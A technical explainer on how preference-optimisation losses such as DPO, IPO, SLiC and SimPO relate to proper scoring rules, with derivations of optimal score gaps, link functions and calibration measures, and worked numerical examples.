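# Proper Scoring Rules and Preference Optimisation Losses

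## Scoring rules and preference losses

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one. Training then adjusts the model, usually by widening the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. Preference optimisation normally follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns from example responses without comparisons. Proper scoring rules are older and come from weather forecasting and statistics. They grade probability forecasts so that forecasters do best by reporting the probabilities they believe.

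A preference loss is also a scoring rule. The model's scores imply a probability that the annotator will pick one response over the other, and the loss evaluates that probability against the actual choice. Whether the rule is proper, and for which probability, determines what we can safely infer from the scores of a preference-trained model.

### Grading a forecast

A scoring rule is a function that takes a probability forecast and the outcome that occurred, and returns a number. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat the number as a reward. Machine learning usually treats it as a loss, so that lower is better and their inequalities flip. Write $L(q, y)$ for the loss when the forecast is $q$ and the outcome is $y$, and suppose that outcomes really follow the distribution $p$. The rule is proper if

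$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\,L(p,y)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\,L(q,y)\quad\text{for every } p \text{ and } q,$$

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $q = p$. Under a proper rule no report beats the true probabilities on average. Under a strictly proper rule every other report does worse.

Suppose the true chance of rain tomorrow is 0.7. Log loss charges the forecaster minus the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. The Brier score charges the squared difference between the reported chance and the outcome, with rain coded as 1 and no rain as 0. A linear loss charges one minus the probability given to what happened, which looks just as reasonable. Zero-one loss only checks whether the forecaster favoured the right side. The expected losses are:

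| Reported chance of rain | Log loss | Brier score | Linear loss | Zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.210 | 0.420 | 0.300 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.250 | 0.340 | 0.300 |
| 1.0 | infinite | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

When the true chance is 0.7, the expected log loss and Brier score are lowest only at a report of $q = 0.7$. The expected Brier score, for example, is $0.21 + (q-0.7)^2$. The expected linear loss is $0.7 - 0.4q$, which is lowest when the forecaster claims certainty, $q = 1$. The same would happen if the true chance were 0.51. The linear loss is therefore improper, "despite its intuitive appeal", as Gneiting and Raftery put it. Zero-one loss is proper but not strictly proper, because reporting the true chance minimises the expected loss, but so does any other report above one half.

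Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters could improve their marks by forecasting something other than what they expected. To fix this, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the squared-error score. His version adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2, twice the scale of the table. In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions, and the forecasts scored 0.19. A forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart would have done best by reporting 0.3 every time, for a score of 0.42. I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score in 1952. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), John McCarthy characterised the proper rules for finitely many outcomes in 1956, and Leonard Savage built a theory of subjective probability on them in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery later extended the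 characterisation to general outcome spaces.

Savage's representation shows how proper scoring rules come from concave functions. For a yes-or-no event, the expected loss $H(p)$ of a forecaster who reports the true chance $p$ is concave in $p$ under any proper rule. For the Brier score it is $p(1-p)$, which has a maximum of 0.25. If the report is fixed at $q$ and the true chance varies, the expected loss follows a straight line that touches the curve $H$ at $q$. Because $H$ is concave, this line never falls below it, so no report has a lower expected loss than the true chance. If $H$ is strictly concave, the line touches it only at $q$ and the rule is strictly proper. Conversely, any smooth concave $H$ yields a proper rule, with loss $H(q) + (1-q)H'(q)$ if the event happens and $H(q) - qH'(q)$ if it does not.

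The gap between the line and the arch is the price of a wrong report. Under the Brier score, reporting 0.9 when the truth is 0.7 costs an extra 0.04, the squared distance between them. Under log loss the extra cost is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

which is 0.154 in this case and is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

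Gneiting and Raftery point out that a strictly proper rule also works as a training loss, because minimising its average over enough data makes the fitted model approach the distribution that produced the data, provided the model family contains it. The theory therefore doesn't require a forecaster with beliefs. For a trained model, an "honest" forecast is one that equals the true frequency.

### Supervised fine-tuning is log loss on whole responses

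In SFT the outcome is an entire response $y$ to a prompt $x$. A language model produces it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Viewed as a probability distribution over responses, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, the model is a policy. The SFT loss is

$$-\log \pi(y\mid x) = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_t\mid x, y_{<t}),$$

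which is the log loss from the table with a much longer list of possible outcomes. Because the rule is strictly proper, Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, note that only one distribution minimises the expected loss: the distribution of the data. If seven in ten of the people who wrote the examples answered a prompt with response A and three with response B, the ideal SFT model generates A 70% of the time. A model that always wrote A would do worse, even if A were the better answer.

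Log loss is a practical choice because it requires only the probability of the response that actually appeared. The Brier score for a whole response would require the probability of every possible response, and there are on the order of $V^T$ of these for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and responses up to $T$ tokens long. Statisticians call a rule local if it uses only the probability of the observed outcome. With more than two outcomes, log loss is the only proper local rule, up to rescaling and terms that do not depend on the forecast. Shao and colleagues avoided this problem by applying the Brier score to each next-token prediction separately. This keeps the same target, because a model that gets every next-token distribution right also gets the distribution over whole responses right.

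Developers do not always want a model to match its data. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good model should recognise it, but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject, as it would after SFT on a representative sample of people. With comparisons, developers can indicate which of the things people write the model should produce.

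### From a reward to the DPO loss

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the established method for using comparisons, fits a separate reward model to the annotators' choices and then trains the policy to achieve high reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from Rafailov and colleagues, skips the reward model. It follows from the RLHF objective in three steps.

The objective rewards good responses and charges for drift:

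$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a frozen model that is usually the SFT checkpoint. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalises moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Without this penalty, the policy could start producing text on which the reward model is unreliable, or collapse onto a single high-reward answer.

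This problem has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum over all responses that makes the probabilities add to one. With a little algebra the objective becomes $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z(x)$. The last term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. It takes the reference policy and multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The catch is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute for language.

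The final step makes $Z(x)$ disappear. Solving the formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Rafailov and colleagues then assume that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Each response has a strength $e^{r}$, and the probability that it wins a comparison is its share of the two strengths. That share equals $\sigma(r_1-r_2)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid. The sigmoid serves as the link, the function that turns a real-valued score into a probability. Only the difference of rewards matters, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. With $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, what remains is the score gap

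$$g=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},$$

and the DPO loss for the pair is $-\log\sigma(g)$. This is log loss again, applied to a yes-or-no event: did the annotator pick this response? Each update pushes the two log-probabilities apart with a weight of $\beta(1-\sigma(g))$, so a pair counts for more when the model gave the annotator's actual choice a low probability. Only the gap enters the loss, and both likelihoods can fall while it improves.

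Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. In summarising Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for a standard RLHF algorithm. These win rates measure the quality of the generated text, so they are good evidence that DPO improves text but almost no evidence about the accuracy of the probabilities $\sigma(g)$.

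Most of the assumptions come from the Bradley–Terry step. It gives every response a single number, so it cannot represent cyclic preferences. It also fixes how preferences combine. If annotators pick A over B with probability 0.7 and B over C with probability 0.7, the model multiplies the odds and predicts that they pick A over C with probability 49/58, or about 0.84. Real annotators may not choose this way. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in *DPO Unchained* that the model does not allow for an annotator who finds two responses incomparable and declines to choose.

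Zhou and colleagues also show how DPO fits Savage's theory. The log loss at the end of DPO's derivation is strictly proper, the KL divergence at the start is the excess expected loss under log loss, and the sigmoid is the canonical link for that loss. Their main result is that designers can vary the loss and the model of human choice independently, so the Bradley–Terry model is one option among many.

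Other preference losses keep the score gap and change what happens to it. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, write the family as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(y_w,y_l)}\big[f(g)\big],$$

where $f$ is a function that slopes downward at zero, so that training at first pushes the gap in the annotator's direction. DPO uses $f(g)=\log(1+e^{-g})$, which is $-\log\sigma(g)$ in another form, while squared and hinge functions give the methods known as IPO and SLiC. Tang and colleagues treat the problem as classification: given two responses, predict the winner. That is a weaker goal than forecasting the winner's probability, in the same way that zero-one loss is weaker than log loss in the rain example.

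### Two forecasts in one model

A preference-trained model contains two probability forecasts, and they concern different events.

The pairwise forecast is the probability that the annotator picks one of two given responses over the other. Under DPO it equals $\sigma(g)$, which depends on both the trained policy and the reference policy. The trained policy is a forecast about text, a probability distribution over every possible response to the prompt. SFT scores that distribution directly, whereas DPO scores the pairwise forecast and changes the policy only because $g$ depends on it.

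A policy's pairwise forecast can differ greatly from how often it generates each response. Suppose annotators pick response A over response B 70% of the time, and the reference policy gives A and B equal probability. A correct pairwise forecast needs $\sigma(g)=0.7$, so $g=\ln(7/3)\approx 0.85$. With $\beta=1$, the trained policy must then generate A and B in the ratio 7 to 3, which happens to match the annotators' split. With $\beta=0.1$, the ratio must be $(7/3)^{10}$, or roughly 4,800 to 1. Both settings are ordinary, and Rafailov and colleagues used both in their experiments on film reviews. The pairwise forecast is exactly right in both cases, but with $\beta=0.1$ the policy hardly ever generates B relative to A.

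Whether DPO is proper depends on which forecast is meant. A loss that is strictly proper for the annotator's choice can still produce a policy whose probabilities match no real-world frequency. This is not a defect in the derivation. A small $\beta$ puts only a weak penalty on departures from the reference policy, so the optimum strongly favours the better response, which may be what a developer wants.

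### Three kinds of calibration

Calibration is agreement between probabilities and observed frequencies. For a yes-or-no event $Y$ and a model that gives it probability $P(X)$ on input $X$, *TCE* (2023) states the condition as

$$\Pr\big(Y=1\mid P(X)=Q\big)=Q\quad\text{for every } Q \text{ that occurs.}$$

Of all the occasions on which the model gives 0.7, the event should happen on 70%.

Calibration is a weaker property than accuracy. Brier's unskilled forecaster, who reported 0.3 on all ten occasions, was perfectly calibrated over them but could not tell which days would be wet. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) makes the general point that a calibrated model can still be far from the true probabilities, as measured by a proper score. A good log loss requires forecasts to separate cases as well as match frequencies, so a change in log loss does not by itself show that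 calibration changed.

With preference models, the word covers at least three different measurements.

Preference probabilities are calibrated if the pairwise forecasts match how often annotators pick the favoured response. For example, if the forecasts are calibrated, annotators will have picked the favoured response in about 70% of the pairs for which $\sigma(g)$ is near 0.7. Calibration is measured against the annotators' choices, whether or not they chose well.

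Calibration of answer probabilities concerns the policy, and the standard is the correct answer. Ask the model multiple-choice questions, take the probability it gives to its top option as its confidence, and compare confidence with accuracy. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) credits to Naeini and colleagues and adopts as its main measure. Sort $N$ answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence, with $n_m$ answers in bin $m$, and compute

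$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(m)-\mathrm{conf}(m)\big|,$$

where acc is the fraction correct in the bin and conf is the average confidence. Suppose a model answers 60 questions with average confidence 0.9 and gets 48 right, then answers 40 with average confidence 0.6 and gets 22 right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

ECE has known weaknesses. It depends on how the analyst draws the bins, though *VOLTA* (2026) describes one of the proposed versions without bins. It also measures calibration only for the top answer, a condition that *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) calls slightly weaker but more practical than calibration over all the options. A constant forecast at the base rate has a perfect ECE of zero, so ECE cannot replace a strictly proper score.

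Neither SFT nor DPO directly trains for this kind of calibration. An SFT model that matched its data perfectly would assign probability 0.5 to the misconception that half the writers hold. DPO's loss measures fit to annotators' choices between responses, and the earlier example shows how much the policy's probabilities can differ from those choices.

Calibration can also be measured for the confidence a model states in its response, such as when it answers a question and adds that it is 80% sure. An evaluator can group answers by the stated figure and apply the ECE formula as before. However, the policy generates this figure like any other text, so it may differ from the probability the model assigns to its answer. SFT trains the model to express confidence as the example writers did, and a preference loss trains it to express confidence in the way annotators preferred. Under either loss,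 the facts affect the stated figure only if the writers or annotators checked it against them.

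## Whether each loss rewards an honest forecast of the annotator's choice

When many annotators compare the same two responses, A and B, to the same prompt, the fraction $p$ who pick A is the preference probability.

Preference datasets usually store the two responses as "chosen" and "rejected". Those names already contain the outcome, which makes it hard to see what the model is forecasting. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) therefore fixes an order for each pair without looking at the label, for instance by hashing the two texts. The label then answers a yes-or-no question: did the annotator pick the response that comes first? With A first, write $d$ for A's score minus B's score. The score gap $g$ between chosen and rejected equals $d$ when the annotator picks A and $-d$ when the annotator picks B, so a loss $f(g)$ has the expected value

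$$R(d)=p\,f(d)+(1-p)\,f(-d).$$

Training can change the gap $d$ but not the preference probability $p$. If each value of $p$ has a different best $d$, anyone who knows the loss can calculate $p$ from the best $d$. The function that does this is called the link, and with it the loss is strictly proper for $p$. If several values of $p$ share the same best $d$, no such function exists.

### Log-odds from DPO and its relatives

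For DPO, $f(g)=\log(1+e^{-g})$, and the slope of the expected loss is

$$R'(d)=\sigma(d)-p.$$

The expected loss falls as the gap $d$ grows while $\sigma(d)$ is below $p$, and rises once $\sigma(d)$ is above $p$, so it is smallest when $\sigma(d)=p$. The best gap is therefore the log-odds of the preference probability, $d=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is about 0.85 at $p=0.7$. DPO's loss is thus strictly proper for the annotator's choice, with the sigmoid as its link.

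Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the same minimiser and bound the accuracy of a policy whose loss is nearly minimal. They define accuracy as how often the ratio of the probability of the annotator's pick to that of the other response is higher under the policy than under the reference policy, with half credit for ties. If the expected log loss exceeds its minimum by $x$, this accuracy falls short of its maximum by at most $\sqrt{2x}$. The bound is loose, since it guarantees an accuracy within one percentage point of the maximum only if the excess loss is at most 0.00005.

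Good accuracy guarantees even less about the loss. A model with $d=5$ on a pair with $p=0.7$ favours the response annotators choose more often, so its accuracy on that pair is the best possible. But it forecasts 0.993, which gives an expected log loss of 1.51, while the honest forecast of 0.7 would give 0.61.

DPO's loss is not the only one with this minimiser. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, build a whole family by matching the model's odds to the annotators' odds. Every smooth, strictly convex function gives one member, and given a flexible enough model all of them have DPO's optimum. One member is $f(g)=e^{-g}-g$. The slope of its expected value is

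$$(1+e^{d})\left[(1-p)-p\,e^{-d}\right],$$

which is zero exactly at the log-odds.

Losses in the family still produced different models. On dialogue generation with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, Kim and colleagues found that several beat DPO on both win rate and diversity. Their method also brought an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to a 55.9% length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of responses to instructions. The losses have the same optimum, but they weight pairs differently during training, and real training does not reach the optimum. Properness therefore does not indicate which loss will produce the best text.

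Not every strictly proper preference loss uses the ordinary sigmoid as its link. Tang and colleagues list the exponential loss $e^{-g}$, from the boosting algorithm AdaBoost, as one that no preference method had yet used. The best gap under this loss is half the log-odds, or 0.42 at $p=0.7$. The correct link is therefore $\sigma(2g)$, and applying the ordinary sigmoid would give 0.60 instead of 0.7. Their list also includes the Savage loss, $(1-\sigma(g))^2$, which is the Brier score of the forecast $\sigma(g)$ and so has the same link as DPO.

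### IPO as a Brier score

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) as an alternative to DPO that does not assume the Bradley–Terry model. Its loss is the squared distance between the log-ratio gap and a fixed target,

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2,$$

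where $\tau$ sets how strongly the method holds the policy to the reference. Scaling the gap by $2\tau$ turns this, up to a constant factor, into $f(g)=(g-1)^2$. Its expected value is

$$R(d)=p(d-1)^2+(1-p)(d+1)^2=\big(d-(2p-1)\big)^2+4p(1-p).$$

The optimal gap is $d=2p-1$, so the link is linear, with $p=(1+d)/2$. At $p=0.7$ the gap is 0.4, and applying DPO's sigmoid to it would give 0.60 instead of 0.7.

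The squared loss is four times the Brier score. If $q=(1+d)/2$ is the forecast that A wins, the loss when A does win is $(d-1)^2=4(1-q)^2$. IPO is therefore also strictly proper for the annotator's choice. The loss does not confine $d$ to the range from −1 to 1, so a trained model can imply a "probability" such as 1.25, although the optimum always implies one between 0 and 1.

These results treat each pair as if the model could set its gap freely. In a policy, the gaps are differences between scores, so A's gap over C must equal A's gap over B plus B's gap over C. Under DPO, the best gaps for each pair add up this way exactly when annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model. Under IPO, the values of $2p-1$ must add up instead, and Bradley–Terry annotators violate this condition. In the earlier example, their preference probabilities were 0.7, 0.7 and 0.84, but if the three pairs are equally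 common, the IPO optimum implies about 0.68, 0.68 and 0.86. According to Azar and colleagues, the fitted gap measures the difference between two responses' average win rates against responses drawn from the distribution that supplied the data. If there are only two responses, this difference determines $p$, but with more, A's gap over B also depends on how both fare against C.

### The majority winner from SLiC's hinge loss

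SLiC uses the hinge loss $f(g)=\max(0,1-g)$, alongside a supervised term that Tang and colleagues leave out of their comparison. For gaps between −1 and 1 its expected value is a straight line,

$$R(d)=1-(2p-1)\,d.$$

When $p$ is strictly between one half and 1, the line slopes down until $d=1$ and the expected loss rises beyond it, so the best gap is 1. Annotators who split 51 to 49 therefore produce the same optimum as annotators who split 99 to 1. At exactly $p=0.5$, every gap between −1 and 1 is optimal, and at $p=1$, every gap of at least 1 is optimal.

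With $q=(1+d)/2$, the hinge loss equals $2(1-q)$, which has the same form as the linear loss from the rain example, so the best policy again gives a forecast of 0 or 1. Changing the link can't fix this, because the annotator's choice probability can no longer be recovered from the gap.

The hinge loss still predicts the winner, which is all that Tang and colleagues require of the family. That may be enough for a developer who only wants the policy to favour the more popular response. A SLiC-trained model will show gaps of many sizes, because pairs share parameters and training stops at some point, but the loss gives no reason to think that a larger gap means stronger agreement among annotators.

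### Reading a gap after training with a target margin

*SimPO* (2024) introduced a method of the same name that drops the reference policy. A response's score is $\beta$ times its average log-probability per token, and the loss includes a target margin $\gamma>0$:

$$f(g)=-\log\sigma(g-\gamma).$$

*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) gives this formula for both SimPO and ODPO, another preference method with a target margin. The analysis below uses only the form of the loss, so it applies regardless of how a method computes its scores.

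*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives the preference model behind SimPO as $\Pr(\text{A over B})=\sigma(d-\gamma)$. The loss looks like a log loss, but this model cannot be right if annotators have to choose, because its two probabilities don't sum to one. With $\gamma=1$ and two equally scored responses ($d=0$), each has a 27% chance of winning, which leaves 46% unassigned.

To find what it does elicit under forced choices, take the expected loss

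$$R(d)=p\log\!\left(1+e^{\gamma-d}\right)+(1-p)\log\!\left(1+e^{\gamma+d}\right)$$

and set its slope to zero. This gives $p\,\sigma(\gamma-d)=(1-p)\,\sigma(\gamma+d)$, or

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{1+e^{d-\gamma}}{1+e^{-d-\gamma}}.$$

Solving for $p$ gives the link:

$$p=\frac{1+e^{d-\gamma}}{2+e^{d-\gamma}+e^{-d-\gamma}}.$$

With $\gamma=0$ this link reduces to the ordinary sigmoid. For any fixed $\gamma$ it rises steadily from 0 to 1 as $d$ increases, so each preference probability has exactly one best gap. SimPO's loss is therefore strictly proper for the annotator's choice if the reader knows $\gamma$ and uses this link.

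The sigmoid is the wrong link here, and the error can be large. Solving the equation the other way, with $o=p/(1-p)$ for the odds, gives

$$d=\log\frac{(o-1)e^{\gamma}+\sqrt{(o-1)^2e^{2\gamma}+4o}}{2}.$$

| Preference probability | Best gap, $\gamma=1$ | Sigmoid reading | Best gap, $\gamma=2$ | Sigmoid reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 1.40 | 0.80 |
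| 0.7 | 1.43 | 0.81 | 2.31 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 3.10 | 0.96 | 4.08 | 0.98 |

At $p=0.7$ and $\gamma=1$, the gap that minimises the loss is 1.43, and none of three ways to convert it into a probability recovers $p$. Applying the sigmoid directly gives 0.81. Subtracting the margin first gives $\sigma(1.43-1)=0.61$. Rescaling the two margin-adjusted probabilities so that they sum to one gives 0.88.

The optimal gap does not always reach the target margin, either. With $\gamma=1$, it is at least 1 only if annotators favour one response at least 64% of the time. Below that level of agreement, widening the gap to 1 would add more loss on the minority's choices than it would remove on the majority's.

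As $\gamma$ grows, the loss behaves more like a hinge. At $\gamma=5$, the loss is minimised at a gap of about 3.5 even when the majority is only 55%, and the sigmoid converts that gap to 0.97. The link can still recover 0.55 in principle, but in practice it maps a wide range of gaps to preference probabilities near one half, so small differences between nearly evenly split pairs become hard to separate from training noise.

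### Margins when annotators may abstain

Zhou and colleagues defend target margins by allowing annotators to abstain. In their framework the probability of picking A over B is $F(d)$ for some strictly increasing function $F$, with

$$F(d)+F(-d)\le 1,$$

and whatever is left over is the chance of abstaining. SimPO's $\sigma(d-\gamma)$ satisfies this condition for any non-negative target margin. The missing 46% in the example above becomes the share of annotators who abstain.

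A lemma in the paper connects margins to proper losses. Multiplying a proper loss for a yes-or-no event of probability $p$ by a positive constant, and adding a constant $c$ whenever the event happens, gives another proper loss. The added term raises the expected loss by $cp$ whatever the forecaster reports, so it cannot change the best report. It does change the loss's canonical link, which comes from the difference between the losses for the two outcomes. For log loss, adding $\gamma$ when the event happens shifts the link by $\gamma$ and produces SimPO's formula.

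Zhou and colleagues compare the shift to the home advantage that statisticians add to models of sports results, which belongs to the same team whoever wins. If B were always the home team, the losses when the annotator chose A and B would be $\log(1+e^{\gamma-d})$ and $\log(1+e^{d-\gamma})$ respectively, and the best gap would satisfy $\sigma(d-\gamma)=p$. The lemma covers this case. SimPO instead subtracts the margin from the lead of whichever response the annotator chose, so the loss when the annotator chooses B is $\log(1+e^{\gamma+d})$. The lemma does not cover this second case, which has the link derived above.

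The main theorem of the paper has the same structure. It takes any strictly increasing function $\psi$, where the training loss is $\psi(-g)$, and any strictly increasing function that turns gaps into probabilities. It then shows that some strictly proper loss connects the two. The proof is constructive. A binary loss has two halves: $\ell_1(q)$ applies when the event happens and $\ell_0(q)$ when it does not. The training loss and the probability function together determine $\ell_0$. Properness then fixes the slope of the other half,

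$$\ell_1'(q)=-\frac{1-q}{q}\,\ell_0'(q),$$

and integrating this gives $\ell_1$. For DPO and the sigmoid, $\ell_0(q)=-\log(1-q)$, and the construction returns $\ell_1(q)=-\log q$, the other half of log loss.

Zhou and colleagues let designers vary the loss and the choice model independently because a suitable proper loss always exists. Their proof uses $\psi$ as the loss when the annotator picks A and constructs a matching loss for when the annotator picks B. But preference training handles a choice of B by applying $\psi$ again with the responses swapped. Under forced choices, this swapped function matches the constructed one only if the proper loss treats the two outcomes symmetrically, as log loss does with the sigmoid. For example, suppose a designer keeps DPO's loss but assumes that annotators choose according to $\sigma(2d)$. The theorem supplies a proper loss for this combination,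 but training on forced choices with $p=0.7$ still produces $d=0.85$, which the designer's choice model converts to a forecast of 0.84 instead of 0.7.

Even if annotators do abstain, minimising SimPO's loss does not recover the true reward gap when the dataset omits the abstentions. With $\gamma=1$ and a true gap of 1.43, annotators who follow the margin model exactly pick A 61% of the time, pick B 8% of the time and abstain otherwise. Among the recorded choices A wins 88%, and the gap that minimises SimPO's loss on those choices is 2.89, twice the true value. Recovering 1.43 requires keeping the abstentions in the data and adding a third term to the loss to score them. The framework shows that a margin is compatible with a coherent account of human choice, but it does not justify treating $\sigma(d-\gamma)$ as the forecast that the annotator picks A when the model was trained on forced choices.

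Zhou and colleagues also tabulate the proper losses behind several existing methods. Each method has one loss for the annotator's choice and another that determines the penalty for leaving the reference policy. DPO uses log loss for both. ORPO and AlphaPO keep DPO's loss for the choice but change the penalty, and AlphaPO does so with a modified log loss that may not be proper. IPO keeps DPO's penalty but scores the choice with a squared loss, which has the same kind of linear link in the table as in the derivation above. In the form they list, the squared loss is proper only for two outcomes, which is enough for forecasting a choice between two responses.

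RRHF scores the choice with the Matushita loss, which contains a constant $\mu$. For positive $\mu$, the loss has an invertible link, and the best gap at $p=0.7$ is $0.44\mu$. As $\mu$ approaches zero, the loss approaches $\max(0,-g)$. The best gap under this limiting loss is zero for every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, so it gives even less information about $p$ than the best gap under SLiC's hinge.

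The main theorem does not cover IPO's actual loss. It requires a loss that never rises as the gap grows in the annotator's direction, but $(g-1)^2$ rises once the gap passes 1. Zhou and colleagues note that losses without this property can cause problems during optimisation. Their table therefore pairs IPO with a version of the squared loss that stays at zero past the turning point. IPO's loss rises only at gaps above 1, which correspond to no probability. It falls steadily between −1 and 1, where $(1+d)/2$ is a valid forecast, and the minimiser derived earlier always lies in that range, so IPO still identifies $p$.

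The theorem does not require the loss to be convex. The Savage loss, for example, levels off for confidently wrong forecasts, so it is not convex in the gap, but its best gap is still the log-odds. Zhou and colleagues ran a small test of another non-convex loss, which follows the exponential loss but levels off at a cap $a$. They used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and an AI judge. Against the model trained with the exponential loss, the model trained with the capped loss won 53.0% of comparisons at $a=3$, 54.5% at $a=6$ and 44.6% at $a=10$. These are averages over two runs, so they show little more than that such losses can train a model.

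### One label per pair

So far $p$ has been the true preference probability, but in a dataset with one label per pair, the observed frequency is always 1 or 0. If the annotator picked A, DPO's loss on the pair is $\log(1+e^{-d})$. This loss has no minimum, because it keeps shrinking toward zero as the gap $d$ grows. It is 0.31 at $d=1$ and 0.007 at $d=5$.

Azar and colleagues built their case for IPO on what happens when A always beats B. The Bradley–Terry model then needs an infinite difference in reward, so the optimal policy gives B zero probability, however large the coefficient on the KL penalty. This can also happen when the data are unanimous only by chance. If the true probability of preferring A is 0.8, three annotators will all pick A about half the time. With a single annotator the data are always unanimous, and one time in five the infinite difference will favour B.

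They argue that standard RLHF avoids the worst of this by accident, because its separate reward model underfits and never reaches infinite rewards. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) also argues that DPO loses a source of regularisation by removing the reward model.

Azar and colleagues demonstrated the effect with three possible responses and no prompt. The dataset contained each pair once, with A beating B, B beating C and A beating C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put essentially all its probability on A at every penalty strength they tried, in all ten repetitions. IPO stayed close to the uniform reference policy when the penalty was strong. The penalty still limits the IPO policy when there are two responses and the winner is certain: the optimum gives the winner a probability of $\sigma(1/(2\tau))$, which is 0.62 at $\tau=1$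 and 0.99 at $\tau=0.1$.

IPO's forecast is no more honest than DPO's. With one label, IPO's best gap is 1, which the linear link maps to $p=1$. Under both losses, the best forecast is the observed frequency, as it should be for a proper loss. To forecast certainty, the policy must move infinitely far under DPO but only a fixed distance under IPO. The finite gap protects the policy from an extreme optimum, but it contains no more information about how other annotators would have voted.

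Other losses in DPO's family can behave worse. For the loss $e^{-g}-g$ from Kim and colleagues, the push to widen the gap never fades to zero, however large the gap gets. At a gap of 5 it is about 150 times as strong as DPO's, although both losses have the same optimum whenever $p$ is strictly between 0 and 1.

The argument for infinite gaps assumes that the model can satisfy every label at once. Tang and colleagues relate it to logistic regression, whose predictions go to infinity when the two classes are separable. Contradictory labels prevent this. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the three gaps must sum to zero, and DPO's best policy is the reference policy. Contradictions between similar prompts also keep the gaps finite. If a model cannot distinguish a thousand pairs on which annotators favour the first response 70% of the time, their labels average out and the best shared gap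 is again 0.85. Single labels can therefore support honest forecasts, but only of the average preference across pairs that the model treats alike. A model large enough to memorise each pair does not average the labels in this way, so its gaps can still grow without limit.

Developers can also keep the gap finite by collecting more labels and training on the fraction of annotators who picked A. The result from Wills and colleagues implies that any such soft label strictly between 0 and 1 has a finite optimum. If four of five annotators pick A, the optimal gap is $\log 4\approx1.39$. But when the true preference probability is 0.8, all five annotators will pick A about a third of the time, and the optimal gap is then infinite again. If the soft labels come from another model, the policy learns to forecast that model's labels.

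Label smoothing replaces each label of 1 with $1-\varepsilon$ and each 0 with $\varepsilon$. With a single label the best gap becomes $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, or 2.20 at $\varepsilon=0.1$. The developer has chosen this number, and it is the same for an obvious winner and a near tie. When the data do contain disagreement, smoothing shifts the forecast to

$$\sigma(d)=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,p.$$

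With $p=0.7$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the expected loss is minimised when the sigmoid equals 0.66. A reader who knows $\varepsilon$ can recover $p$ from this value, so smoothed DPO remains strictly proper under the corrected link.

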